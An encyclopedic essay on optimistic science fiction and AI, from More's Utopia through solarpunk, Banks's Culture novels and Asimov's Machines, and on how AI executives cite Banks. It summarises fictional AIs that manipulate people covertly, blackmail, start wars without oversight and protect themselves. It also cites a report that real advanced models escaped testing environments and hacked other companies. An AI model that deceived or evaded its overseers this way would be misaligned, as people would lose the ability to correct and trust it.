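# Optimistic science fiction and the imagining of societies with advanced AI

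## What optimistic science fiction is and why it is being written about AI

Optimistic science fiction depicts futures in which people have used powerful technology well. It grew out of utopian writing, which is named after Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516, and now includes novels, short stories and film trailers. Since about 2010, foundations, universities and companies have commissioned such fiction, and lately they have asked for stories about artificial intelligence (AI). They hope that stories about well-governed futures can help a society choose what to do about AI.

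One of the larger efforts to promote this fiction is the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for "optimistic sci-fi" films. XPRIZE, a foundation known for prize contests in fields such as private spaceflight and carbon removal, launched it in 2026. Entrants submit a three-minute trailer or short film. Fortune (2026) reported in March that five finalists receive $100,000 each and the winner receives a further $2.5 million to make a full-length film. Google, a partner in the contest, asked for films of an "optimistic, technology-forward future" and pointed entrants to its own AI tools for making them. The contest had received more than 2,500 entries by the end of August (Kelley, 2026, *Future Vision XPRIZE*). Because a company that sells AI has an interest in pleasant stories about it, who commissions these films matters as well as what they depict.

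These stories reach a public that already lives with AI. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) observed in November that billions of people deal with AI daily and that AI agents discover new mathematical results. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) described in October an urgent public debate over how to govern AI, after advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

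### The terms

The standard definitions come from the scholars Lyman Tower Sargent and Gregory Claeys, in their *Utopia Reader* (1999), and are reproduced in RevolutionSF's *Utopia, Dystopia, Watevatopia* (2008). Sargent and Claeys define a utopia as a nonexistent society that an author describes in detail and normally locates in time and space. A "eutopia" is a utopia that the author meant readers of the day to see as considerably better than their own society. Everyday English uses "utopia" only for this kind, and such a society need not be perfect. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward 2000–1887* (1888), a tour of a socialist America in the year 2000, is a typical example.

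Whether a work counts as optimistic depends on its author's intention, and readers may well recoil from the society it describes. Charlotte Perkins Gilman presented *Herland* (1915), a country of women without men, as a place to try out new social conditions. *Twentieth-Century Utopian Literature* (Stock, 2022) points out that Gilman also stressed that its inhabitants came of "Aryan stock". Anyone who proposes to guide policy with utopias has to consider that "better" always means better in someone's judgment.

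A dystopia is a detailed picture of a society considerably worse than the author's own. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a World State breeds, conditions and drugs its population into contentment. Many dystopias still contain some hope. Jergenson (2020), in *Utopian Discourse in Contemporary Speculative Fiction*, follows the critic Tom Moylan in distinguishing dystopia from anti-utopia. A dystopian writer, on this view, may leave open the chance of a better society after the story ends, which an anti-utopian writer rules out.

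Moylan also introduced the term "critical utopia", in a 1980 article that Velcro City's *This opposition imagination* identifies as the canonical source. The term describes books whose authors show the faults and conflicts of the good society and "reject utopia as blueprint while preserving it as dream". Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), subtitled *An Ambiguous Utopia*, is the usual example. Its anarchist settlers live on the moon of a rich and unequal planet and have to struggle with opponents at home and abroad.

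Several newer labels overlap. Solarpunk is a genre and a movement whose writers and artists imagine fair, ecologically sound societies using technology under local or shared control. In Becky Chambers's *Monk and Robot* novellas (2021–2022), people have left their "Factory Age" behind and returned half a continent to the wild, and the hero travels in a pedal-powered wagon with a solar panel on its roof. Hopepunk, which The Butterflies and Aliens Library lists among the offshoots of cyberpunk, describes an attitude more than a setting. Its characters keep caring for one another and resisting in a world that may stay bad. Octavia Butler's *Parable of the Sower* (1993), in which a teenage narrator leads a band of survivors out of a ruined California suburb to found a new community, would qualify as hopepunk, although Edge Effects' *Solarpunk Narrates Futures Beyond Climate Despair* counts it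 as solarpunk.

Protopia is Kevin Kelly's word for a future that improves in small, continuous steps and is workably better than today, though not flawless. The Protopian Prize, a 2026 fiction contest with Kelly among its judges, is for stories of this kind and has separate awards for "Public AI" and "Democratic Futures". Cory Doctorow's *The Lost Cause* fits the description, since it depicts a United States that has adopted a Green New Deal and is making progress while climate deniers try to sabotage it. Sarena Ulibarri, an editor of solarpunk anthologies, also counts the novel as solarpunk in *The Best Solarpunk Books*, an interview with Bishop.

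Worldbuilding is a craft rather than a genre. It means constructing a consistent imagined world, with its own history and institutions, in which stories can take place. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has run worldbuilding contests. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports that entrants wrote stories about a plausible, positive world in 2045.

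### From More's island to solarpunk

More based his title on the Greek for "no place", with a pun on "good place". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Utopias* judges that his book contains far more satire than practical politics. For two and a half centuries, most of his successors also set their ideal societies elsewhere in the world. The historians Frank and Fritzie Manuel argued that the decisive change came when writers moved the good society from another place to another time. Readers could compare a distant island with home, but a society set in the future led them to ask how to get there, and from then on utopias could pass for statements about what might really happen. Louis-Sébastien Mercier's 1771 novel about the year 2440 went further and presented human perfectibility as inevitable with the help of science and the mechanical arts.

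The heyday of the technological utopia began with Bellamy, whose novel also started a short-lived political movement. Jergenson cites a count of at least 200 literary utopias published in the United States between 1888 and the early twentieth century. In Britain, H. G. Wells became the leading prophet of progress with books such as *A Modern Utopia* (1905). The ugly side of his confidence appears in *Anticipations* (1901), in which an enlightened elite builds a World State and improves the population through selective breeding. Stock connects this plan with fears at the time of working-class "degeneration".

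William Morris soon answered Bellamy with *News from Nowhere* (1890), in which he objected to the prospect of people living in idleness while machines supplied their needs, and described a pastoral England of satisfying work instead. Utopian writers have disagreed about this ever since. Iain Banks favored the machines in his *Culture* novels, which began in 1987 and depict a galactic society without scarcity, managed by AIs, while solarpunk writers mostly agree with Morris.

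Faith in both kinds of utopia was already weakening before the First World War. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) shows people who depend on a machine for everything and whose minds have stagnated. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and depicts a robot uprising. Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, written at about the same time, imagines factory discipline as a whole system of government. Huxley wrote *Brave New World* partly as a reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's cheerful forecasts for science, and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* followed in 1949. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dystopias*, after the Second World War dystopia stopped being mainly a literary warning and became "an actual pattern of expectation".

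Novels are weak evidence for so large a claim. Jergenson cautions against reading the swings between utopia and dystopia as a record of the public mood, because hard times can produce consoling visions as easily as bleak ones. The American utopias of the 1890s, for example, were a response to the damage done by industrialisation. A workable plot also needs conflict, and a revolt against tyranny provides more of it than a well-run public service does, so some of the imbalance towards dystopias may be due more to the needs of storytelling than to despair.

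Utopias returned in the 1970s, shaped by feminism and ecology. Moylan classes Joanna Russ's *The Female Man* (1975) and Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976) as critical utopias, along with Le Guin's novel. Ernest Callenbach's *Ecotopia* (1975) came three years after *The Limits to Growth*, which warned of exponential growth in population and industry. Dystopia regained its lead in the 1980s and has kept it. Sargent's bibliography of utopian literature listed 126 novels and stories for 2019, 72 of them explicitly described as dystopias in its notes. Jergenson adds that most of the others were dystopias too.

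Against this background, a few people online asked for something else, and they named it before there were many stories. The word "solarpunk" first appeared in "From Steampunk to Solarpunk", an anonymous post on the blog Republic of the Bees; EAC Magazine (2026) dates the post to 27 May 2008. According to lunariis, in *A Brief History of Solarpunk*, the blogger was responding to the voyage of the *Beluga SkySails*, a cargo ship that used a computer-controlled kite to help its engines. In a passage quoted in Climate-KIC's *Solarpunk* (2018), the blogger argued that if oil is no longer cheap, it makes economic sense to revive older technologies that ran on wind and sun.

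The first solarpunk anthology, *Solarpunk: histórias ecológicas e fantásticas em um mundo sustentável*, came from São Paulo. Gerson Lodi-Ribeiro edited its nine stories, by writers from Brazil and Portugal. It is often dated to 2012, as in Sustainable Practice's *Wild Authors*, but the publisher gives 2013, and the earlier date, which comes from an Amazon listing, is probably wrong according to Author Wars' *Solarpunk*. The stories are darker than the later genre. In one, large corporations run a sustainable world, and Cogbill-Seiders, in *Solarpunk*, reads the whole collection as a reminder that clean energy does not guarantee equality, freedom or justice. The Solarpunk Community's later *A Solarpunk Manifesto* would exclude some of these stories, because it says solarpunk can be utopian or merely optimistic "but never dystopian".

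Two online posts in 2014 set out solarpunk's aesthetic and its politics. Solarpunk Press' *Manifestos of note* dates the Tumblr user missolivialouise's description of the aesthetic to 10 August and Adam Flynn's "Solarpunk: Notes toward a manifesto" to 4 September. Flynn's notes appeared on the site of Project Hieroglyph, which the novelist Neal Stephenson had founded in 2011 to encourage more hopeful science fiction. In Project Hieroglyph's *Solarpunk* (2014), Flynn called for an opposition that "begins with infrastructure as a form of resistance". For example, a town that makes some of its own power can bargain with a utility that might otherwise cut it off. Flynn also dismissed most promises of the transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology, as individualist and unsustainable. Ulibarri similarly says that solarpunk change comes from the bottom up, without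 waiting for governments or corporations. Solarpunk and a Google-backed film prize can both be called optimistic, but their optimism is about quite different things.

### Expectations, imaginaries and imagination

The sociology of expectations, which Vicsek and Pinter summarise, offers a reason to think that pictures of the future can affect the future, whether or not they are fictional. In this account, what people expect of a new technology helps to steer its development. If investors, engineers and ministers all expect a certain machine to matter in ten years, investors fund it, students train to build it and ministries plan around it. Each of these actions makes the expected result easier to reach. People who expect harm ask for caution and regulation, and their demands also change what engineers build. A dominant expectation can also keep people from seeing other possibilities.

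Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim took the idea further in 2009 with the "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable future, achieved through technology, that a group shares and its institutions act on. They developed it by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American state presented itself as a responsible regulator that had to contain a dangerous technology, while in South Korea nuclear power stood for national development. The reactors were similar, but different visions of the nation accompanied different policies. Even a popular novel is one author's vision, and it contributes to an imaginary only when a group adopts that vision and ministries, companies or other bodies begin to work towards it.

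Fiction could also have an earlier effect, on what people can imagine. Vicsek and Pinter distinguish imagination, what someone can envision, from expectation, what that person thinks likely. One of the Hungarian students they interviewed, when asked to describe a very negative distant future with AI and robots, answered, "Like the Matrix!", after the film in which machines hold humanity captive. Later she said that *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* had been her first thoughts, but that on reflection she did not believe things would turn out like that. The films had shaped what she could imagine but had little effect on what she expected. A hopeful film might do no more than this, so a sponsor who counted the people able to describe its world would not learn how many thought that world likely, or how many would work to bring it about.

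### Three views of what the fiction is good for

Some writers argue that the public needs good futures to aim at. Sargent, in *In Defense of Utopia*, calls utopian visions "absolutely essential", while conceding that they can be dangerous, especially when ideology distorts the hope for a better life or powerful people capture it. McKee, in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, wrote in October 2026 that young people are paralysed by despair and that filmmakers, writers and educators must champion a future whose problems people can solve. The historian Warren Belasco, quoted by Perlego, wrote that utopias are meant to be self-fulfilling and dystopias self-defeating.

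Others value fiction that questions its own utopia, and take Moylan's critical utopias as their model. Vicsek and Pinter lean toward this view. They want detailed positive visions of AI but distrust technological optimism that conceals inequality. On this view, a story is valuable if it shows readers what sacrifices a good society requires, who makes them, and what its members still disagree about.

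The sceptics doubt that either form of this fiction is much of a guide to AI. Yu scored well-known stories on how closely they matched the way AI developed. In the best match, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise digital creatures over years, whereas the method that worked was to train one very large language model on a huge amount of data. Yu does not think prediction is the point of science fiction, and likes it for exploring how life might go in a given circumstance. Accuracy still matters, however, when legislators take their idea of AI from a novel.

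The three views disagree about whether an imagined good future must be attractive enough to rally people or open enough to argue with, and about how closely it must match the technology before it can inform a decision. They also disagree about whether a story affects only what readers can picture or also changes what they expect, what they do and what their institutions build.

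## Fiction in which benevolent machines run an abundant society

The best-known picture of a good society run by machines is Iain M. Banks's Culture, a spacefaring civilisation of some thirty trillion people who live mostly on ships and enormous artificial habitats. Banks told Roberts, who interviewed him in 2010 for a doctorate on the subject, that he had been imagining it since the 1970s. Many of the novels follow spies, mercenaries and outsiders at the Culture's edges, so readers only glimpse its everyday government. Banks described much of the rest in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). The essay opens with a reminder that the Culture does not exist, and parts of the essay are a joke, but Banks also used it to argue seriously for a planned economy.

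### How the Culture governs itself

The most powerful citizens are the Minds, AIs so far beyond human intelligence that one of them, in *Look to Windward* (2000), describes its kind as "close to gods". Every starship has a Mind that serves as its brain. Most people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. An AI at the centre of the ring, often a Mind, helps to run transport, factories and maintenance, and serves as a library and telephone exchange. Drones, robots of roughly human intelligence, are citizens too. Other AIs design each new Mind to want to live, to want to understand things and to enjoy its own thinking.

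Nobody in the Culture uses money, because almost nothing is scarce. Automated factories make what people need, and Banks specified that the computers that run them are too simple to be conscious, so that the Culture exploits neither people nor machines. When a job needs intelligent supervision, people or machines do it because they enjoy it, and the Culture can adjust the amount of this work to suit how many citizens want to feel useful. Scarcity occasionally returns. In *Look to Windward*, more people want to attend a symphony's premiere than the arena can hold, and they trade so many favours for seats that they nearly reinvent money.

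Banks held that a planned economy could be more productive and more moral than a market. He thought the planned economies of the twentieth century had lacked the constant participation of ordinary citizens in choosing the goals. The Culture has moved beyond even democratic planning, to an economy that Banks thought hardly worth describing separately from the rest of life. He did not explain how the Culture made this change.

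The Culture makes political decisions by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and every citizen has one vote. On a local question, everyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may take part, human or machine. The Hub, an Orbital's central AI, then usually carries out the result. People serve in rotation as go-betweens and have little executive power, and the Culture keeps quite strictly to a rule that the more someone wants power, the less they should get. Passengers on a starship have less say. They may suggest a larger park on board or a detour to watch a supernova, and Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

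One weakness of this arrangement is that the AI that carries out a vote also runs the library and communications network that people use to decide how to vote, and Banks described no separate body that could check it. A voter who suspected the Hub of slanting the information would have to ask another Mind for help.

The Culture has no laws, only manners. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations and finds sarcastic articles about himself on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he does not kill again. People who dream of ruling others can act this out in elaborate games. Minds are treated in much the same way. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* reads people's thoughts without their permission, which is about the worst thing a Mind can do short of killing. The other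 ships shun it and call it by an obscene nickname, but it continues to operate.

According to Banks, nothing in the Culture is compulsory. People may turn down the genetic changes that most citizens are born with, choose biological immortality over the usual lifespan of three and a half to four centuries, or leave for another civilisation. Those who leave lose the Culture's technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival so that they do not start with too great an advantage over the locals, and it may interfere later. An AI with a personality problem can accept redesign, a smaller role or a similarly restricted exile.

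### The vote on the Idiran war

The largest decision in the Culture's history was whether to fight the Idirans, a deeply religious species that was conquering its way across the galaxy. In the appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first Culture novel, Banks explained that the Culture went to war more for its peace of mind than for its safety. Its people lived for pleasure and justified this to themselves by the good their society did elsewhere. They could hardly keep justifying it if they let the Idirans conquer freely.

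Ships and habitats voted independently on whether to go to war, and most chose war. The minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction just before the fighting began. After the war some of its members rejoined, but many would not unless the majority renounced any future use of force. Millions of ships, hundreds of Orbitals and whole star systems remained outside.

The majority had no way to conscript the minority. An Orbital makes nearly everything it needs, so the majority had no taxes or supplies to withhold, and an attack would have destroyed what it wanted to keep. Anyone whose own Orbital voted for war could move to a neutral one and live equally well. Few dissenters on Earth have had that option, and the right to leave a country is worth much less to someone who would arrive elsewhere with no home or income.

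People outside the Culture who lived in the path of the war had no say in the vote, although it affected them most. According to Banks's appendix, the war lasted 48 years and caused about 851 billion casualties, including machines. The Minds did most of the Culture's fighting. In *Look to Windward*, one of them, by then the Hub of an Orbital, tells another character that during the war it destroyed Orbitals to keep them from the enemy and killed several thousand inhabitants who had refused to leave.

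The Culture's citizens do not vote on every conflict. In *Excession*, a group of Minds secretly manoeuvres a cruel, warlike species called the Affront into starting a war, so that the Culture will have grounds to defeat and reform it. The citizens never vote on the plot, and nobody outside the group would have known about it if other Minds had not uncovered it.

### Asimov's Machines and Star Trek's computers

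Isaac Asimov had imagined machine planners decades earlier, in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*. Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, calculate what everyone should produce, and human officials and managers act on their advice. Then small errors appear, such as 20,000 tons of excess steel and a two-month delay on a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, is ignoring their instructions, and he considers banning it.

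Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, thinks instead that the Machines expect some managers to disobey and allow for this in their calculations. In her view, they arranged the errors themselves, making each one just large enough to make an opponent lose his position but too small to do anyone else much harm. Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole, and because humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves first. They will not admit this because knowing it would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds it horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

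Any manager in the story can formally overrule a Machine, but the Machine will already have planned for it. The First Law is the only protection against abuse. No human can check how a Machine interprets it, because engineers used each generation of calculating brains to design the next until they could no longer understand the results. Asimov also says little about how the world reached this point. Byerley recalls that robots made the quarrel between capitalism and communism pointless and that the old nations gave way to the regions.

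Computers have less authority in *Star Trek*, the television series that many engineers credit with inspiring real devices. The ship's computer answers questions and helps to fly the ship, but the captain gives the orders. When a computer does take charge, the heroes usually have to stop it. In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), a machine has kept a whole planet docile for 6,000 years, and Captain Kirk persuades it to destroy itself. In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Kirk's space service, Starfleet, lets an experimental computer command his ship in a war game. The computer attacks with full force and kills the crew of another ship before Kirk persuades it to shut down.

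People in the later series live in abundance without a machine government. Replicators make food and goods on request, and in the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) Captain Picard says that money no longer exists and that people work to better themselves. Their United Federation of Planets has a president, a council and courts, so officers and judges can overrule a computer and one another. The film also shows this society's beginning, when humans first meet aliens in 2063, after a third world war. Viewers see almost nothing of the decades in which a ruined Earth ended poverty and abandoned money.

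Because the machines in *Star Trek* are tools, its writers had to face the possibility that one of them might be a person. In "The Measure of a Man" (1989), the scientist Commander Maddox wants to take apart the android officer Data to build more like him. Data refuses and tries to resign. Captain Louvois, the local judge, first rules that he is Starfleet's property, and Picard demands a full hearing. Data's friend Commander Riker has to argue against him, or Louvois will let her ruling stand. To show that Data is a machine, Riker switches him off. Picard replies that if Starfleet owned thousands of Datas, they would be a race of slaves. He also asks Maddox to define a sentient being. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and has to concede that Data is at least intelligent.

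Louvois decides that Data is not property and may choose for himself. She leaves open whether he is conscious and what happens to other machines. In "Author, Author" (2001), an arbitrator gives a holographic doctor rights over a novel he has written but declines to call him a person. The episode ends with other holograms of his model doing manual labour at a mine.

Banks avoided this problem by making every conscious machine a citizen and leaving the factory machines without consciousness. But he then had the opposite problem, because some of those citizens are far more powerful than the rest.

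### The machines' good will and the charge that people are pets

Banks thought it "quite possible" that AIs would agree to further the aims of the civilisation that made them, and added in passing that their designers might be able to improve the odds. He also gave the Minds a motive for looking after people. A machine could in principle turn the whole universe into copies of itself, but he believed any sophisticated AI would find this boring, because understanding is a pleasure only while there is something left to understand.

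This assumes that intelligence brings curiosity and a sense of fun. A machine might be extremely good at reaching its goals without ever getting bored, and then it would have no such reason to stop. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) lists four assumptions on which the Culture depends, including that the AIs' priorities agree with people's, which he considers very unlikely. The escapes from test environments that Finn described, by systems far weaker than a Mind, also suggest that this assumption is not a minor one. Banks did allow for a few badly made AIs, but his remedies work only if the great majority of Minds are sound and can contain the others.

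Banks also left the Culture's origins vague. He called its formation one of two "untold stories" behind the novels, more troubled than its later manner would suggest and too complicated to relate in the essay. But he did offer a theory of why something like it should arise. States and corporations control people by controlling territory, and they would struggle to hold self-sufficient ships and habitats that could break away. Many such rebellions might fail, but one success would be enough. People who depended on one another to stay alive in a vacuum would also learn to share, and he summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without".

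The theory explains how habitats might escape a government, but not how the first powerful AIs came to be on the habitats' side. A government with such AIs might find the habitats much easier to control. The theory also does not help a society that encounters advanced AI while still living on one planet. Banks wondered whether humans were rational enough ever to build such a civilisation.

Some of Banks's own characters object that people may have lost something by depending on machines, even benevolent ones. In *Consider Phlebas*, Horza, who fights for the Idirans, tells a Culture agent that her people are "ruled by your machines" and are an evolutionary dead end. Ziller, the exiled composer in *Look to Windward*, thinks citizens who have removed every danger from their lives are so bored that they have to invent new ones. The critics' favourite word, "pets", comes from Banks himself, who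 wrote that humans and drones on a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Boucher and McAvan (2026) use that phrase in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* to argue more broadly that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and that ordinary politics disappears as a result. Their quotation omits Banks's statement that humans and drones are unnecessary for running starships, which are not where most of the Culture's people live. Banks also put drones, which are machines with minds like a person's, in the same position as humans. A drone is no freer on a starship than a human passenger, so the division in the Culture is between the Minds and everyone else.

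Banks replied that people in the Culture, unlike pets, can vote, refuse, and leave. He took the danger of uselessness seriously, and thought a stable society had to balance freedom against people's need to feel that they contribute. A few contribute by joining Contact, and the rest take vicarious pride in its good works. He also expected people's choices to expose injustice. Because citizens can change sex at will, for example, a society that treated women worse would soon have fewer of them, and the imbalance would create pressure for reform.

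All this answers the complaint about boredom better than the complaint about power. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone tempts Gurgeh, a champion board game player, into cheating and then blackmails him, which leads him to accept a mission for Contact in the distant Empire of Azad. The reader learns only on the last page that the drone was working for Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, all along. Nobody forced Gurgeh to go, and in that sense the Culture kept its promise that nothing is compulsory, but machines that can predict a person this well have little need to force him.

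Banks's later readers have defended his novels more often than the system of government in them. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads *Consider Phlebas* as the story of a man who gradually loses his prejudices against machine intelligence and realises he has fought on the wrong side. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale, with "dark places and puzzles" and perhaps the beginnings of a case against itself. Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, praises Banks for imagining a future transformed first by culture and only then by technology. He recalls a friend who compared the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand, saying that any breed let loose there would turn into the same dog within a few generations.

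If Heath is right, Banks had good reason to skip the engineering, since he was more interested in what people would come to value once it was finished. That is a fair defence of a novelist, but it is less useful to someone who has to do the engineering. Heath's comparison is also not entirely comforting, because a way of life can spread everywhere without being the best one.

### What the heads of AI companies say they take from it

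Several technology executives have named Banks among their favourite writers, and Boucher and McAvan have collected many of their statements. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called him "a huge personal favourite", Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for a public reading list, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the Culture as "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan believe that such readers miss the irony and take Special Circumstances as a licence to do harm now for the sake of a better future. Most of the remarks are too brief to support this claim. They establish that the executives admire the books and that Hassabis thinks of them when he pictures success.

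Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, has drawn predictions from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In 2018 he described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about, and SpaceX lands its rockets on sea platforms named after Culture ships. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 he predicted money would disappear once AI and robots could satisfy every human need, and pointed to the Culture novels as the best imagining of such a world. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he said "Money won't matter in 2036" because machines would be producing more than people could possibly consume, according to THISDAYLIVE's *Elon Musk Predicts Money Won't Be Relevant in 10 Years* (2026). He also promised a "universal high income", which seems inconsistent with a world without money. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he expected humans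 to no longer be in control in ten years.

Musk has adopted the Culture's abundance and rule by machines but left out most of its politics. Banks was a socialist, and nobody in the Culture owns the factories, whereas Musk's companies own their robots and AI systems. Abundance alone would not oblige an owner to share the goods. The contrast showed in June 2026, when SpaceX's stock market flotation took Musk's fortune past $1.1 trillion. Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, asked him whether money was losing its value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much" (Fortune, 2026). Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) criticises his reading of the novels.

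Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the Culture more cautiously. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI might do for health, poverty, peace and work if everything went well. He wanted to avoid a "sci-fi" tone because he thought it made people take the subject less seriously and brought in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. Near the end, though, he discussed *The Player of Games*, in which the Empire of Azad chooses its leaders through a complex game that reveals each player's political outlook. Gurgeh gets the better of the emperor, and Amodei took this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a contest that a ruthless society designed.

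Amodei's reasons do not depend on the novel. He argued that most people agree children should not die of preventable diseases, and that it is a short step from there to thinking everyone's children deserve the same protection. Most also agree that society should punish people who attack others without cause, which is close to wanting consistent rules for everybody. He argued that intuitions like these add up over time and tend to lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that AI could bring people there sooner. Boucher and McAvan summarise him as saying that the Culture wins because it uses AI to cut short competition and violence, but Amodei credited the values.

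Amodei did not propose the Culture's form of government, which has no laws. He wanted AI to make courts fairer without replacing judges, and he wanted a coalition of democracies to keep the lead in AI. The blog Continuations nevertheless finds in the essay "a deep longing for a submission to gods", citing its title, which comes from a poem, and its closing pages on Banks. But Amodei also warned in the essay against describing technological goals in religious terms, so the charge rests more on his choice of examples than on his recommendations.

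The example is awkward for Amodei's argument. Gurgeh plays well, but he is in Azad only because the Culture's secret service deceived him, and the same service has planned for the empire to collapse. A reader could as easily conclude that the Culture wins because it has cleverer spies. Amodei was also least certain about how an economy would work once people's work is no longer needed, which is the part of the future Banks described most confidently. He mentioned a universal basic income, and an economy of AI systems that would give people resources according to what the systems judged worth rewarding, but said that nobody had yet done a good job of envisioning what would be required.

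## Fiction in which communities decide what technology to use

The citizens of Banks's Culture can vote on anything, but they depend on the Minds to inform them and carry out the result. Other writers of utopias have left such decisions to people, usually in societies much smaller and poorer than the Culture. Current Affairs' *How Solarpunk Fiction Defies Dystopian Doomerism* finds a "conscious selectivity" in these books, whose characters use advanced technology where it helps them live well and do without it elsewhere. This selectivity is more a preference than a form of government, and the novels differ a good deal over who decides which machines are worth having.

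### Repair panels and village councils

In Callenbach's *Ecotopia*, northern California, Oregon and Washington have left the United States, and William Weston, a vain and sceptical American reporter, visits the new country. He finds videophones, solar heating, a 20-hour working week and houses of biodegradable plastic that their owners can design and mend. Callenbach took everyday matters such as sewage and shopping as seriously as high politics, and the controls on technology he imagined apply to everyday life.

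A company that wants to sell a new appliance must first give a pilot model to a panel of ten ordinary people. It may start production only if all ten can fix the likely breakdowns with basic tools. Study groups from consumer co-operatives, advised by scientists, also publish lists of "bad practices". Listed products stay legal, but their sales usually collapse. Laws deal with the more serious hazards, such as petrol engines.

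The repair panel costs little to run, and the maker has to show that a product can be repaired before anyone depends on it. But the panel tests only for repairability. It would pass a chainsaw, whatever its effect on a forest, and fail a pacemaker. The ten panellists could not repair a computer chip either, though they might be able to replace a faulty one.

In Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, councils decide what technology to use. The heroine, Connie Ramos, is a Mexican American woman confined to a New York psychiatric hospital. In her mind she visits Mattapoisett, a Massachusetts village in 2137. Each village draws lots for a representative to the township's planning council. Representatives serve for a year, spending the first three months alongside their predecessor and the last three alongside their successor. On the council, an Earth Advocate speaks for the environment and an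 Animal Advocate speaks for animals. Both are chosen by lot from people who have dreamed that they should hold the post.

In Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time*, council members argue until they are close to agreement, which Connie's guide, Luciente, admits can be tiring. After a bitter fight, the winners have to feed the losers and give them presents. This makes losing easier to bear, though it doesn't improve the decision itself. It matters because the community will need the losers to take part in the next decision.

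The villagers' largest open quarrel is about human genes. Their babies grow in a machine called the brooder, and technicians already watch for birth defects and for genes linked to disease. A faction called the Shapers also wants to breed people for chosen traits. Luciente belongs to the Mixers, who reply that nobody can know objectively what people ought to become. Piercy sides with the Mixers but never settles the dispute, and she makes their case harder to defend. About forty years earlier, the grand council had decided to breed a higher proportion of dark-skinned people and to mix genes widely, so that race and culture would no longer go together. A Shaper could fairly ask why that was acceptable if breeding for other chosen traits is not.

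In Connie's own time, doctors put an implant in her brain to control her behaviour and barely pretend to ask her. Mattapoisett may decide wrongly about shaping, but the people who have to live with the decision will have argued about it first.

### Machines that live apart

Le Guin's *Always Coming Home* (1985) takes the form of an anthropologist's notes on the Kesh, who live in small villages in what was once California's Napa Valley, long after industrial civilisation has gone. The Kesh have some electricity and a few trains. They share the planet with the City of Mind, a network of self-governing computers at thousands of sites, some of them in space. Its only purpose is to collect and store information. Human towns have terminals, called Exchanges, where people can request information from the City and report what they have been doing. The City does not rule people or advise them on how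 to live.

Nobody restricts what people may ask the Exchange, so the Kesh limit their technology by custom and by not wanting very much. Their warlike neighbours, the Condor, get designs for weapons through the Exchange and build a giant armoured vehicle and some aircraft. The vehicle gets stuck in the ground, the aircraft crash, and the Condor ruin themselves in the attempt because their world has so little fuel and metal left.

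Such an open library is safe in Le Guin's book because she set it on a planet with depleted resources, where people without steel can't use the plans for a tank. Making a disease or malicious software takes far less material, so a City that gave out the recipe or the code to anyone who asked would endanger the people around it.

In Chambers's *Monk and Robot* novellas, the machines make the decision. On the moon Panga, robots worked in the factories day and night until they unexpectedly became conscious. People invited them to stay as free citizens, but the robots declined because all they had known was "a life of human design", and they went to live in the wilderness. In the Parting Promise, people agreed not to follow them or seek them out. Generations later, a robot named Mosscap walks out of the woods, meets the tea monk Dex and asks what people need.

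The people of Panga kept their promise even though it meant losing their workforce and nobody could have forced them to keep it. According to Current Affairs, they generally agree that the robots left just in time to save them from ecological collapse. Keeping the promise turned out to be good for everyone, so Chambers did not have to show what the same people would have done if they had needed the robots to run hospitals.

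### How the watershed network decides

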